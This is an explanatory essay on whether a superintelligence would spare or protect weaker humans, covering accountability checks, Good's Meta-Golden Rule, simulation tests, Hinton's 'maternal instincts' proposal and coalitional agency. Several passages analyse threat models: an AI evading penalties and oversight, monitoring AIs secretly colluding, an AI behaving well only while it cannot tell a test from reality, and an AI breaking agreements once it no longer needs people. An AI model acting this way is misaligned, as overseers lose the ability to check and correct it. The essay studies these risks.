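
| Check | Central bank | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences | People may be unable to follow its reasoning even if they can see all of it |
| Answerability | Officials testify to legislators, whose economists can assess the answers | Legislators may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one |
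| Sanctions | Politicians can appoint new leaders | The AI may be able to evade penalties, and replacing staff has no equivalent |

If a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its officials or replace them. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all three checks weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the superintelligence's performance for themselves. Suppose each check misses one abuse in five. If the checks fail independently, only one abuse in 125 gets past all three. If they all fail whenever the overseers can't understand what happened, one in five does.

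Legitimacy and non-domination both depend on people's ability to evaluate how power is used. On the view of legitimacy that Rost takes from the philosopher John Rawls, citizens must be able to assess the reasons for how a government uses its power. To avoid domination, they must be able to contest its decisions, which is difficult if they can't tell when it has overstepped. So when people can no longer evaluate an AI that has authority over them, that authority is no longer legitimate or accountable, and they lose their protection against domination. Rost thinks better institutions could help with some other problems, such as relying on a single system, but that legitimacy and domination would need new theories.

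It matters a great deal why people can't follow the reasoning. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicted reoffending, although its developer kept the workings secret, a problem that disclosure could have solved. Rost contrasts this secrecy with reasoning that people couldn't follow even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligence to reason this way, because an AI limited to thoughts that humans can follow would lose its advantage.

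That last step seems too quick. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a route through a maze, so an AI could be far better than people at finding plans and still offer plans that they could check. Checking is harder when results take decades or have many causes, and Rost adds that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it. A government might reasonably trust an AI's flood warnings after comparing them with a few years of floods, but have no comparable way to assess how it ran the economy.

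Rost therefore suggests limiting the AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. But the limits might not last. If the AI did its first job well, legislatures might freely give it another, and in a crisis people might welcome its help and approve it afterwards. The Romans sometimes gave one man emergency powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the emergency in sixteen days and resigned, but he lived among people who expected him to give up power and could punish him if he didn't.

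One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that a failure may expose a limit of the theory instead of a fault in the ruler. Someone who cares only about good results might still accept a ruler they couldn't understand. But Rost points out that even they would need a way to notice if the results turned bad.

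Rost sees promise in having several superintelligences with different goals watch one another, which might reduce both domination and the danger of relying on one system. People could then benefit from checks they were too weak to carry out themselves. But they would still have to work out whether the AIs were restraining one another or had secretly reached an agreement.

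## Could an agent spare the weaker because it may itself meet someone stronger?

A superintelligence that people couldn't punish might still worry about meeting something stronger than itself. The statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that would design ever better machines, proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" for this situation. The computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge paraphrased it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it.

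Following the ordinary golden rule can benefit you because the person you treat well may return the favour. Under Good's rule, the favour goes to someone who can't return it, so any reward has to come from somebody else. Vinge thought the idea was wonderful, but most of his friends didn't believe it, because the payoff is "so hard to articulate".

We can at least say how large the payoff would have to be. Suppose it costs an agent c to spare a weaker one. Let s be the chance that it will later face a stronger agent, and L what it would lose if that agent treated it badly. Finally, let d be how much more likely the stronger agent is to treat it well if it spares the weaker one than if it doesn't. Sparing the weaker agent is worthwhile if

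s × d × L > c

For example, an AI might gain 1 unit by taking the resources people live on, and lose 1,000 units if a stronger agent did the same to it. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of facing such an agent. The stronger agent is 80 percent likely to treat it well if it spares people, and 20 percent likely if it doesn't. The difference between those probabilities, d, is 0.6, so sparing people is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 60 units, far more than the 1 unit the AI gives up. The break-even value of d is c ÷ (s × L) = 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.01.

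| Situation | c | s | L | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI in the example | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| People need much more | 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| The AI is fairly sure that nobody is stronger | 1 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| The AI is almost certain that nobody is stronger | 1 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 2 (impossible) |
| Good treatment would save the AI only 1 unit | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10 (impossible) |

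The last row matters because L is only what good treatment would save, which may be much less than everything the AI owns. If the AI leaves people one planet and takes the rest, a stronger agent that follows the same rule might leave the AI one planet. If the AI valued all planets equally, it would be giving up one for certain in return for a small chance of keeping one. The rule works better for an agent that values its first few planets most. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks human values are like this, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

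### Observers and tests

A stronger agent might treat an AI well because it knows the AI treated people well. Chakrabarti (2025) wrote a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, updating a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström and colleagues. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens may judge an AI by how it treated humans. Radio signals have been leaving Earth for decades, so the AI couldn't be sure of hiding that people had lived here.

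In this case, d depends on what the aliens want. They might not care about people, and a much stronger alien has little to fear from an AI it can't trust. Reputation probably matters more among agents of similar strength. The letter also mentions agents that the AI creates, which seem a more likely source of danger than aliens. Because nothing travels faster than light, an AI would have trouble controlling agents it had sent to distant stars, and their goals might drift from its own. By sparing its makers, the AI could help establish a norm that protects it from the agents it created. But those agents would have to care about the norm, and they might well consider the AI a bigger threat to them than people had ever been to it.

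The AI might also be in a test. Chakrabarti points out in his letter that people may run a massive number of simulations before they release a powerful AI, and that an AI that destroys the simulated people would show that it can't be trusted. Suppose the testers always shut down an AI that does this and never shut down one that doesn't. Then d is 1, and the AI in the example should spare people if it thinks the chance that it is in a test is more than one in a thousand.

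This argument could work on a completely selfish AI, but only while the AI can't tell a test from reality. People would find it hard to fool a superintelligence. The letter suggests that other AIs, perhaps superior ones, might help them, but people with such allies would have less to fear from this AI. The AI also has to guess what the people or aliens running the simulation want. Historians studying how civilisations end, for example, might not mind if it destroyed everyone.

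### Similar reasoners

The stronger agent may not need to know anything about what the AI did. Oesterheld (2017) explains why in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, using a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. Hofstadter argued that players who know they think alike should give, because each can expect the others to reach the same decision. He called this reasoning superrationality.

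Whether this reasoning is good depends on one's theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, agents should consider only what their choices cause, and one player's choice doesn't cause another's. Under evidential decision theory, they should consider what their choices are evidence of, and a player who gives has evidence that similar players are giving too. Experiments can't settle the dispute. As Oesterheld concedes, if someone does well by cooperating with an exact copy, a causal decision theorist will say the copy would have cooperated anyway, and the person would have done even better by defecting.

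A version that Oesterheld calls the donation ladder is closer to Good's rule. The players are in a long line and don't know their positions. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player down, who has no way to repay it. Suppose each player's choice has an 80 percent chance of matching the choice of the player above. Then a player who gives can expect 0.8 × $5 = $4, and one who keeps the money can expect 0.2 × $5 + $2 = $3. In general, giving is better if d, the difference between the chances of receiving $5 in the two cases, is above 0.4.

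So an agent may have reason to spare a weaker one that has nothing to offer, because the benefit it expects would come from stronger agents. According to Oesterheld, Gary Drescher makes the same point in *Good and Real* (2006), where he calls this reasoning subjunctive reciprocity and uses it to justify much seemingly altruistic behaviour.

Oesterheld applies the idea to civilisations that have hidden themselves, so that none knows which is the most powerful. The leader of one discovers a primitive civilisation that still suffers from diseases the leader's machines could cure instantly. Advisers recommend destroying it and using its resources. The leader has a reason to refuse if more powerful civilisations are likely to reason the same way about the leader's own civilisation.

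### What if an agent knows it is the strongest?

If everyone knows their position on the ladder, the top player gains nothing by giving and keeps the money. The second player can predict this, so they expect nothing from above and keep the money too. The same reasoning applies to each player below. Player 42 keeps the money only because of a chain of reasoning about the 41 players above. Oesterheld suggests that human players that far down might do better by not thinking about the chain. A superintelligence would probably find it harder not to notice the chain.

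One reply is that the strongest agent may not know that it is the strongest. In Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a superintelligence wakes up in a universe nearly 13 billion years old and concludes that it is almost certainly not the first. It expects an older one to destroy it, so it builds a model of the oldest superintelligence and tries to negotiate a surrender. The simulated superintelligence really is the oldest, but it is frightened too, because it made the same calculation when it woke up and concluded that it probably wasn't. They agree that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values when this isn't too inconvenient, or at least leave it a star system of its own.

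The model then makes a demand that matters more to people: superintelligences must also spare any species that might one day build one. Its reason is that living creatures built it, and it would never have existed if an older superintelligence had wiped them out first. It threatens to destroy any superintelligence that hasn't committed to sparing such species. One reader of the story objected that an AI that already exists gains nothing from this demand, and that carrying out the threat could mean fighting a rival with far more resources. The story's answer is that the AI should act as though its choice could determine whether it ever came to exist. That is a lot to ask of an agent that is already safe. The demand also does less to protect people from an AI they have already built, since their extinction would no longer prevent it from existing.

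Another reply is that an agent can commit itself before it learns its position. In a ladder of 1,000 players, someone who doesn't yet know their place has a 99.9 percent chance of being below another player. If everyone commits to giving, each can expect almost $5, compared with $2 if nobody does. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it sticks to the policy it would have chosen before it had such information. An updateless AI would keep sparing weaker agents even after discovering that it was the strongest. Designers would have to build this in, or the AI would have to adopt it while still unsure of its strength. Oesterheld thinks work on giving AI systems the right decision theory could be among the most effective ways to do good.

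### The cosmic host

Bostrom extends the argument to the whole of existence. His "cosmic host" is whatever being or group of beings has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of superintelligences, civilisations that span galaxies, the people running our simulation, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may well be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

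The host could influence an AI it can't reach. Suppose the AI cares about how many paperclips exist anywhere. A distant member of the host could predict how the AI will behave and make paperclips only if it expects the AI to behave well. Members of the host could also coordinate by predicting one another's behavior, and so arrive at shared norms. Bostrom argues that people have moral and self-interested reasons to respect these norms and to build a superintelligence that does so.

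This could give even the strongest AI in a galaxy a reason for restraint, but it isn't clear that the norms would protect people. Bostrom considers the possibility that most AIs that turn out differently from what their makers intended end up with the same goal. If the host consisted largely of such AIs, it might prefer that people also fail to give their AI the values they want. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on assumptions that need better support, about what advanced AIs and aliens want and whether they come to think alike. People can't ask the host, so they can only guess at its norms by imagining what it would want.

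Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better at working out the norms and the reasons for following them. But he admits that some of the self-interested reasons depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might not have. So an AI might work out exactly what the host wants and discover that it can safely ignore those wishes.

### Would unlike minds choose alike?

Another weakness of the argument from similar reasoners is that a stronger agent may not think much like the AI. Oesterheld accepts that most agents are far from copies of one another, but replies that weak correlations can add up. If an agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by just 1 percentage point, it can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of the first, but this can't be the general pattern, because if A always does the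 opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

These large numbers help only if the AI cares about places it will never visit. An AI worried about one stronger neighbour needs that neighbour's choice to match its own, and a billion other agents are irrelevant. In the first example, 1 percent is exactly the break-even point.

However, the AI only needs to think like the stronger agents it might meet, not like the people it spares, and two superintelligences may have more in common with each other than either has with a human. They could also share a decision theory while having completely different goals. A harder problem is whether the AI's choice about people is similar enough to a stronger agent's choice about the AI. The stronger agent might see the AI as a dangerous rival, whereas the AI sees people as harmless, so they could reach different decisions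 even if they reasoned identically. Oesterheld acknowledges that when agents face different choices, it is hard to draw conclusions about one agent's choice from another's.

Vinge wrote that if people could follow Good's rule, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is in the universe. By that standard, the way people treat pigs is weak evidence that such kindness is less plausible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on this kind of cooperation lists later work on unequal partners and on whether human choices are analogous to AIs' choices, but adds that the subject isn't one of the organisation's current priorities.

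### Which inferiors?

Good's rule leaves open which inferiors count. Mice and bacteria are also inferior to a superintelligence, which could hardly do anything without disturbing bacteria. Oesterheld answers that agents can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, because every agent that does cooperate this way will know that the exclusion can't affect it. An agent that excludes anyone else risks being excluded by stronger agents that reason similarly.

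This would leave out a lot of people. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and some of those who cooperated did so for what he considered the wrong reasons. Babies can't do this kind of reasoning. The AI might still include all these people, because it doesn't know what a stronger agent would require. It might be a form of reasoning that the AI has never thought of, just as most people have never thought of superrationality.

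The AI could protect more beings as long as it expected to gain more than it gave up. Suppose that including people who don't reason superrationally means giving up 1 more unit and raises d by 0.02. In the first example, that increase in d is worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2 units, so the AI should include them. If leaving every planet with bacteria untouched means giving up 100 units and also raises d by 0.02, the AI should not protect the bacteria.

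The AI would also have to decide what it means to treat people as it would want a stronger agent to treat it. An AI that wanted only paperclips might not mind being destroyed by a stronger agent, provided that agent then made plenty of paperclips. If it treated people the same way, it might destroy them and then pursue what it took to be their goals. People would be safer if the AI recognised that, unlike itself, most of them want to be alive to see their goals achieved.

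## What does the care of parents for children show?

Parents look after babies who can't repay them, punish them or understand what their parents are doing. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people should try to build AI that looks after them in the same way.

### Hinton's proposal

In August 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would still care about people after surpassing them. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that he criticised companies for trying instead to keep people dominant over submissive machines. He expected much smarter machines to get around any controls, and to manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He said a mother controlled by her baby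 was the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build in such instincts technically.

Hinton explained his reasoning further in TMTPost's interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that mothers evolved to find their babies' crying unbearable and to be rewarded by hormones for being kind. An AI with similar instincts could rewrite its own code to remove them, but Hinton argued that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because they know the baby would suffer. Yudkowsky makes the same argument with his example of Gandhi and the pill. Hinton thought that if one AI mother turned against people, only the other AI mothers could restrain it.

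Hinton has since sounded less sure. In May 2026, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. In October, EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) relayed a news agency's report that he had questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to change its own code. He doesn't think current systems have such a disposition. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

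Other AI researchers objected to different parts of Hinton's idea. Fei-Fei Li, who also spoke at Ai4, told CNN that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and that nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling values in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* explains that LeCun wants systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. But Hinton objects to relying on subservience because he thinks it won't last, so the two disagree more than LeCun suggests.

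Futurism quotes LeCun as having earlier pointed out that political, business and military leaders often direct people smarter than themselves. This seems to contradict Hinton's claim that babies are the only case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one, but the gap in intelligence there is small, and a president can dismiss an adviser. Parasites are a better counterexample. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled organism, makes infected rats less afraid of the smell of cats, which helps it get into a cat, where it reproduces. Because the parasite changes the rat's fears and can't outwit it, this example supports Hinton's broader point that a much less intelligent party has to influence what the more intelligent one wants.

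Saying that the baby controls its mother is also misleading. A crying baby can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated. Its needs determine much of what she does, but she decides what those needs are. In the terms used earlier, the baby receives care without respect. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". For anyone worried about domination by a kind master, that is a reason against having AI mothers.

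### Why parents care

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how evolution could favour helping relatives at one's own expense. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread if

r × b > c

Here b is how many extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is how many the helper gives up. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper. It is 1/2 between parent and child and 1/8 between first cousins. So the gene can spread if, for each offspring the helper gives up, the helper's child has more than two extra offspring or the helper's first cousin has more than eight.

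The formula does not depend on whether the relative can retaliate or return the favour. This makes parental care very different from trade or a truce, both of which weaken as the other side loses leverage.

However, Hamilton's rule doesn't imply that the care must be very strong. In Mohseni's model, an agent helps when α × benefit is more than (1 − α) × cost. This matches Hamilton's rule when α ÷ (1 − α) = r, so a relatedness of 1/2 corresponds to an α of 1/3. The comparison is loose, because Hamilton was counting offspring and a mother may love her child far more than the formula suggests. But Hinton wants AI to care about people more than about itself, which would need an α above 1/2, and an AI with insatiable goals could need an even higher α.

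Even a devoted parent's interests don't fully match the child's. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers considers a mother who could keep feeding one child or save her strength for later ones. Let B be the benefit of more milk to this child and C the resulting loss to its future siblings. The mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours feeding this one while ½B > ½C, or B > C. The child is fully related to itself and only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours demanding milk while B > ½C.

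Suppose another month of milk gives a baby aged t months a benefit of 10 − t units and always takes 4 units from its future siblings. The mother does best to stop at six months, when the benefit has fallen to 4 units. The baby does best to continue until eight months, when the benefit is 2 units. If the later children will have a different father, the baby is related to them by only 1/4 and does best to continue until nine months. Before six months, mother and baby both want feeding to continue, and after nine months, both want it to stop.

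Trivers points out that a child can't throw its mother to the ground and nurse at will, so it has to persuade her. It may cry as though it were hungrier or younger than it is, and mothers who learn to discount this do better. A fetus can influence its mother more directly. The biologist David Haig argued in 1993 that the placenta releases hormones that raise the sugar in the mother's blood, and that her body responds by producing more insulin.

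An AI mother would have no genes to pass on, but it would have more than eight billion children. If it cared about them all equally, it would be like the mother in Trivers's theory, and each person would want more from it than it was willing to give. People would probably also learn to exaggerate their needs.

### When parents don't care

Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether there is a maternal instinct. Evidence from animals suggests that something like one exists but needs the right conditions. Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid pups. If experimenters keep them with pups for about a week, most begin to look after the pups, even without the hormones of pregnancy.

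Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) used light to activate a particular group of brain cells in such males. The males stopped attacking the pups and groomed them instead. When the researchers destroyed these cells in females, the females cared for pups less. Activating the cells presumably didn't make the males more intelligent, so the experiment supports the idea that care is separate from intelligence. It is also mildly encouraging for Hinton, since it suggests that some brains have a distinct mechanism for care that can be switched on.

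Parental instincts can also respond to the wrong creature. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick's open mouth and loud begging trigger feeding. LeCun notes that people and many other animals protect helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. Evolution favoured care because it helped relatives, but the care it produced is a response to cues. An AI trained to care about people might also respond to cues, and it could then find something other than people that produced those cues more strongly.

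Human adoption is the best evidence that strong care doesn't require genetic relatedness. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (Hamilton, Cheng and Powell, 2007) compared how much money, time and attention American families gave to first-graders, and found that couples who had adopted gave at least as much as couples raising their genetic children. The adoptive couples had wanted a child enough to go through the adoption process, so they aren't typical of all adults. Stepparents, by contrast, often choose a partner who happens to have a child. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that stepparents killed young children at a much higher rate than genetic parents did, though later researchers dispute how large the difference is. Very few stepparents do this, but the contrast with adoptive parents suggests that choosing to care for a child matters.

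Genetic parents sometimes withhold care too. In *Homicide* (1988), Daly and Wilson reviewed accounts of infanticide from a sample of 60 societies. Common reasons included that the baby was deformed or very ill, that another man was the father, or that the mother had twins or nobody to help her. Most of these fit Hamilton's rule, since they reduce the benefit of care or increase its cost.

In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes describes mothers in a very poor shantytown in north-east Brazil who withheld food and affection from babies they thought would die anyway. One mother had given up on her starving son. Scheper-Hughes fed him against the advice of other women, and he survived and became very close to his mother. So parents who are capable of caring for a child can fail to do so, and can start to care again when the child's prospects improve.

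Hinton told TMTPost that mothers want the best even for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are. Many do, but the record of infanticide shows that this care evolved to be conditional. Developers would need to make an AI's care more reliable than a human parent's. They could leave out the conditions, because an AI doesn't have to save resources for later children.

### Care that aims at independence

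The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, thinks most theories of human relationships don't describe care well. In a 2023 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, she contrasts care with a social contract, in which each side gives something to get something in return. A carer gives much more than they get, and aims to help the other person pursue their own goals, which may be quite different from the carer's. Her book *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016) similarly distinguishes parents who try to shape a child into a particular kind of adult, as a carpenter makes a chair, from parents who, like gardeners, provide a safe, rich place to grow without knowing how the child will turn out.

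On this view, a parent succeeds when the child no longer needs them. This changes when it makes sense to override the child. In the earlier treatment example, if a patient judges correctly only half the time (q = 0.5), letting them decide is worth 1 unit on average, while going ahead without asking is worth 2. A parent may still let a child with a q of 0.5 decide, because practice improves judgement. If q eventually rises to 0.9, each later decision is worth 5, so the parent loses at most 1 unit on each early decision to gain 3 on each later one.

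A person beside a superintelligence may never improve that much. If q stays at 0.5, a carer interested only in the person's welfare has no reason to let them practise. Loving parents refrain from running their children's lives largely because the children will grow up and because they will have to manage without their parents. Neither reason need apply to an AI that doesn't age. BetaKit describes a slide on which Hinton said that a maternal AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

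Some children depend on their parents for life. A six-year-old girl known as Ashley had severe brain damage and would never walk or talk. In 2004, doctors in Seattle gave her hormones to keep her small and removed her womb and breast buds. Her parents, who by all accounts loved her, argued that this would make her more comfortable and let them keep lifting her and taking her on family outings. Many disabled people were appalled. Whether or not the parents were right, carers who expect someone never to become independent may alter that person to make the care easier.

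Disability campaigners have also challenged the assumption that dependent adults can't make choices. An alternative to guardianship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone, is supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options and the person decides. The United Nations convention on disability rights, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Supported decision-making is perhaps a better model than motherhood for what Li wants from AI, because it gives people a say without requiring them to become as capable as their helpers, though it does require the helpers to explain the options honestly.

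A superintelligence that cared in Gopnik's sense might go further and try to make people more capable, by teaching them or enhancing their minds. Hinton's picture leaves this out. Such an AI would have to accept that people may one day overrule it, as good parents accept that their children may overrule them.

### Outgrowing one's goals

Hinton's argument that an AI mother would refuse to stop caring assumes that she can choose which goals to keep. Children mostly can't make that choice. An eight-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting may be horrified to hear that he will enjoy it in a few years, but puberty will change his mind anyway. Developers can similarly change an AI's goals through training, without the AI's agreement. So an AI that wanted to keep caring about people could still lose that goal as it became more capable.

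People outgrow some goals because they learn more. A four-year-old who wants to be a dinosaur gives up the goal after learning that it is impossible. Other goals disappear because they were only means to something else, like collecting gold stars to please a teacher. Attachments often last much longer. Adults who have abandoned every ambition they had at six may still love their sister. An AI's concern for people would probably be safer as an attachment to particular people than as a conclusion from beliefs the AI might later revise. Attachments can still fail, though, as they do when siblings stop speaking to each other.

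People also underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people said they had changed more in the past decade than people ten years younger expected to change in the next one. An AI might predict its own changes better, but its sincere assurance that it will always care about people isn't strong evidence that it will.

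If an agent outgrows a goal, it may not owe its earlier self anything. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes someone who, when young, badly wanted to be a poet, even if they later lost the desire. Parfit thinks few people would feel bound to write poetry because of that old desire. He finds promises harder. In another example, a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he begs her. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her.

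An AI could make a similar arrangement while it still cared about people. But someone would have to take the wife's role, and people couldn't hold a superintelligence to a promise it wanted to break. Another AI might be able to, if its own ideals had lasted.

### AI as humanity's children

Other writers reverse Hinton's comparison and treat AI systems as the children. A post by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, quotes the science fiction writer David Brin, who points out that every generation creates beings that start out helpless and sometimes become more brilliant than their parents can imagine, and that parents have long handled this mostly without disaster. The post credits the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) with the most influential early version of the idea. Moravec, however, expected the machines to work for us for a while, then seek their own fortunes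 while we, the parents, "silently fade away".

Human children inherit most of what makes them care about other people. In a reply to Brin that the post quotes, the writer Michael Anissimov argues that the motives for belonging to a society evolved over millions of years, and that an AI will have them only if someone deliberately builds them in. Models that learn from human writing may pick up more of these motives than he expected, but they wouldn't necessarily be reliable.

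Natural selection also favours care for parents less strongly than care for children. A child and a parent are related by 1/2 in both directions, but an elderly parent will have few or no more offspring, so the benefit b in Hamilton's rule is usually small. Among other animals, grown offspring rarely feed their ageing parents. Many people do look after theirs, but they seem to rely more on affection, custom and a sense of duty. The comparison with children is a weaker reason for hope than the comparison with mothers, because it puts people in the place of elderly parents, and natural selection has mostly not favoured caring for them.

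Whether AI systems would owe their makers anything depends on what grown children owe their parents. The philosopher Jane English argues in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979) that they owe no debt, because they didn't ask for their parents' sacrifices and an unrequested favour doesn't create one. In her view, children's duties to their parents come from the love or friendship between them, and end if it does. Others think gratitude is enough to create a duty. Either way, a company that built an AI to make money and trained it to obey would have a fairly weak claim on its loyalty. A separate argument, that AI might identify with humans as its precursors, doesn't depend on a debt.

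The Foresight post argues, in reply to Anissimov, that belonging to civilisation has such great advantages that it would be the only rational choice for AI systems. This argument doesn't rely on gratitude. But like the gains from trade, these advantages protect people only while AI systems still need human help. Brin himself hopes that many powerful minds will hold one another to account under civil rules.

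Since 2013, Chinese law has required adult children who live apart from their elderly parents to visit or contact them often. A frail mother can't enforce this law herself, so she depends on courts run by other people's adult children.

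## What do agents composed of smaller agents show?

A weaker agent can be part of a stronger one, as an employee is part of a company and a cell is part of a body, whereas a child depends on a parent but is a separate agent. Some arrangements in which one agent is part of another have lasted for more than a billion years despite huge gaps in capability, so they may show what could keep people and a superintelligence together.

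### Wholes and parts that both have goals

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls this pattern hierarchical agency. In *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024), an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, he applies the term to any system where it is useful to describe both the whole and its parts as having goals. We can often predict what a company will do from its goals without knowing who works there, which isn't true of a crowd in a shopping centre. The company is a superagent, and its employees are subagents.

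A superagent can be weaker than its subagents, so we can't tell whose goals will prevail just from knowing which agent contains which. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some goals of its own but is much weaker than the students in it. Similarly, a person with a staff of AI systems might be the weakest member of the team, and the team might be weaker than any of the AIs would be alone.

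Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of smaller agents that would do for them what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. It should represent wholes and parts as the same kind of object, so that it can be applied again at the next level up. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also be able to describe real situations, such as a superagent gaining agency at its subagents' expense. Its objects must have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Kulveit knows of no theory that does all this. He hopes such a theory could eventually define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its parts.

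Models of markets come fairly close, because traders affect prices and prices affect traders. But Kulveit worries that traders with less computing power may lose out to the others. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the interviewer, Filan, mentions a model of a mind as an auction, in which many simple agents bid to control the next action. The model works partly because its designer gives every bidder a regular allowance, so even one that has lost a million times can bid again.

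Kulveit also applies the idea to individual people. He thinks some of them run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives. One reader objected that human minds aren't made of agents, and that this picture is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Filan isn't sure he accepts the picture either. The objection seems reasonable, since a motive such as a craving for cake needn't be able to plan, but it doesn't apply to companies or states, whose parts are undoubtedly agents.

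### Agreements between unequal parts

If an AI's goals behaved like subagents, the weaker ones might survive as the AI became more intelligent. *Coalitional agency* (Richard Ngo, 2024) assumes that goals act to protect themselves, and that the AI also wants to make its goals more systematic. These aims bargain with one another, and outside incentives affect their bargaining positions but don't dominate the result. A "dumb" subagent could then stay influential because it gained influence early, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. Ngo calls the idea speculative, partly because it's unclear whether an AI's goals could be aware of their situation.

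How well a weak part of an agent fares depends on how the agent combines its parts' interests. Suppose a person and an AI merge into one agent that has one unit of resources to divide. The person gets a payoff of x from a share x, and the AI, which is far more productive, gets 100(1 − x). If the merged agent maximises the sum of these payoffs, 100 − 99x, it gives the person nothing. Giving the person's payoff more weight changes nothing until that weight exceeds 100 times the AI's, at which point the person gets everything.

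If the merged agent instead maximises the product of the payoffs, x × 100(1 − x), each side gets half the resources, however productive the AI is. Ngo draws on arguments by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that a group formed by bargaining needn't act like one agent maximising a single total.

This equal split assumes that neither side could get anything alone. If the AI could make 90 units without the person, and only its gain beyond that counts, the product becomes x × (10 − 100x) and the person's share falls from half to a twentieth. A person who made the agreement while the AI still needed them would get ten times as much as one who waited. But the AI would later do better by breaking that agreement.

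Ngo asks what would make such an agreement binding when nobody can enforce it. His tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can expect its future self to break its own. He adds that keeping old promises usually takes few resources once an agent has become much more capable, and he hopes that AIs will treat humans this way. His argument gives an agent a good reason to trust itself over time but a weaker reason to keep its promises to humans, because an AI could honour every promise to its earlier versions without honouring any to us. One reader supported Ngo by citing the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for tolerating local religions and customs, but added the condition "if you surrendered!" in a footnote.

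Human oversight might still strengthen any part of an AI that shares human goals. Ngo suggests that such a subagent could gain influence over the others because it could warn people about them, even if it never did. This would work only while people could act on such a warning.

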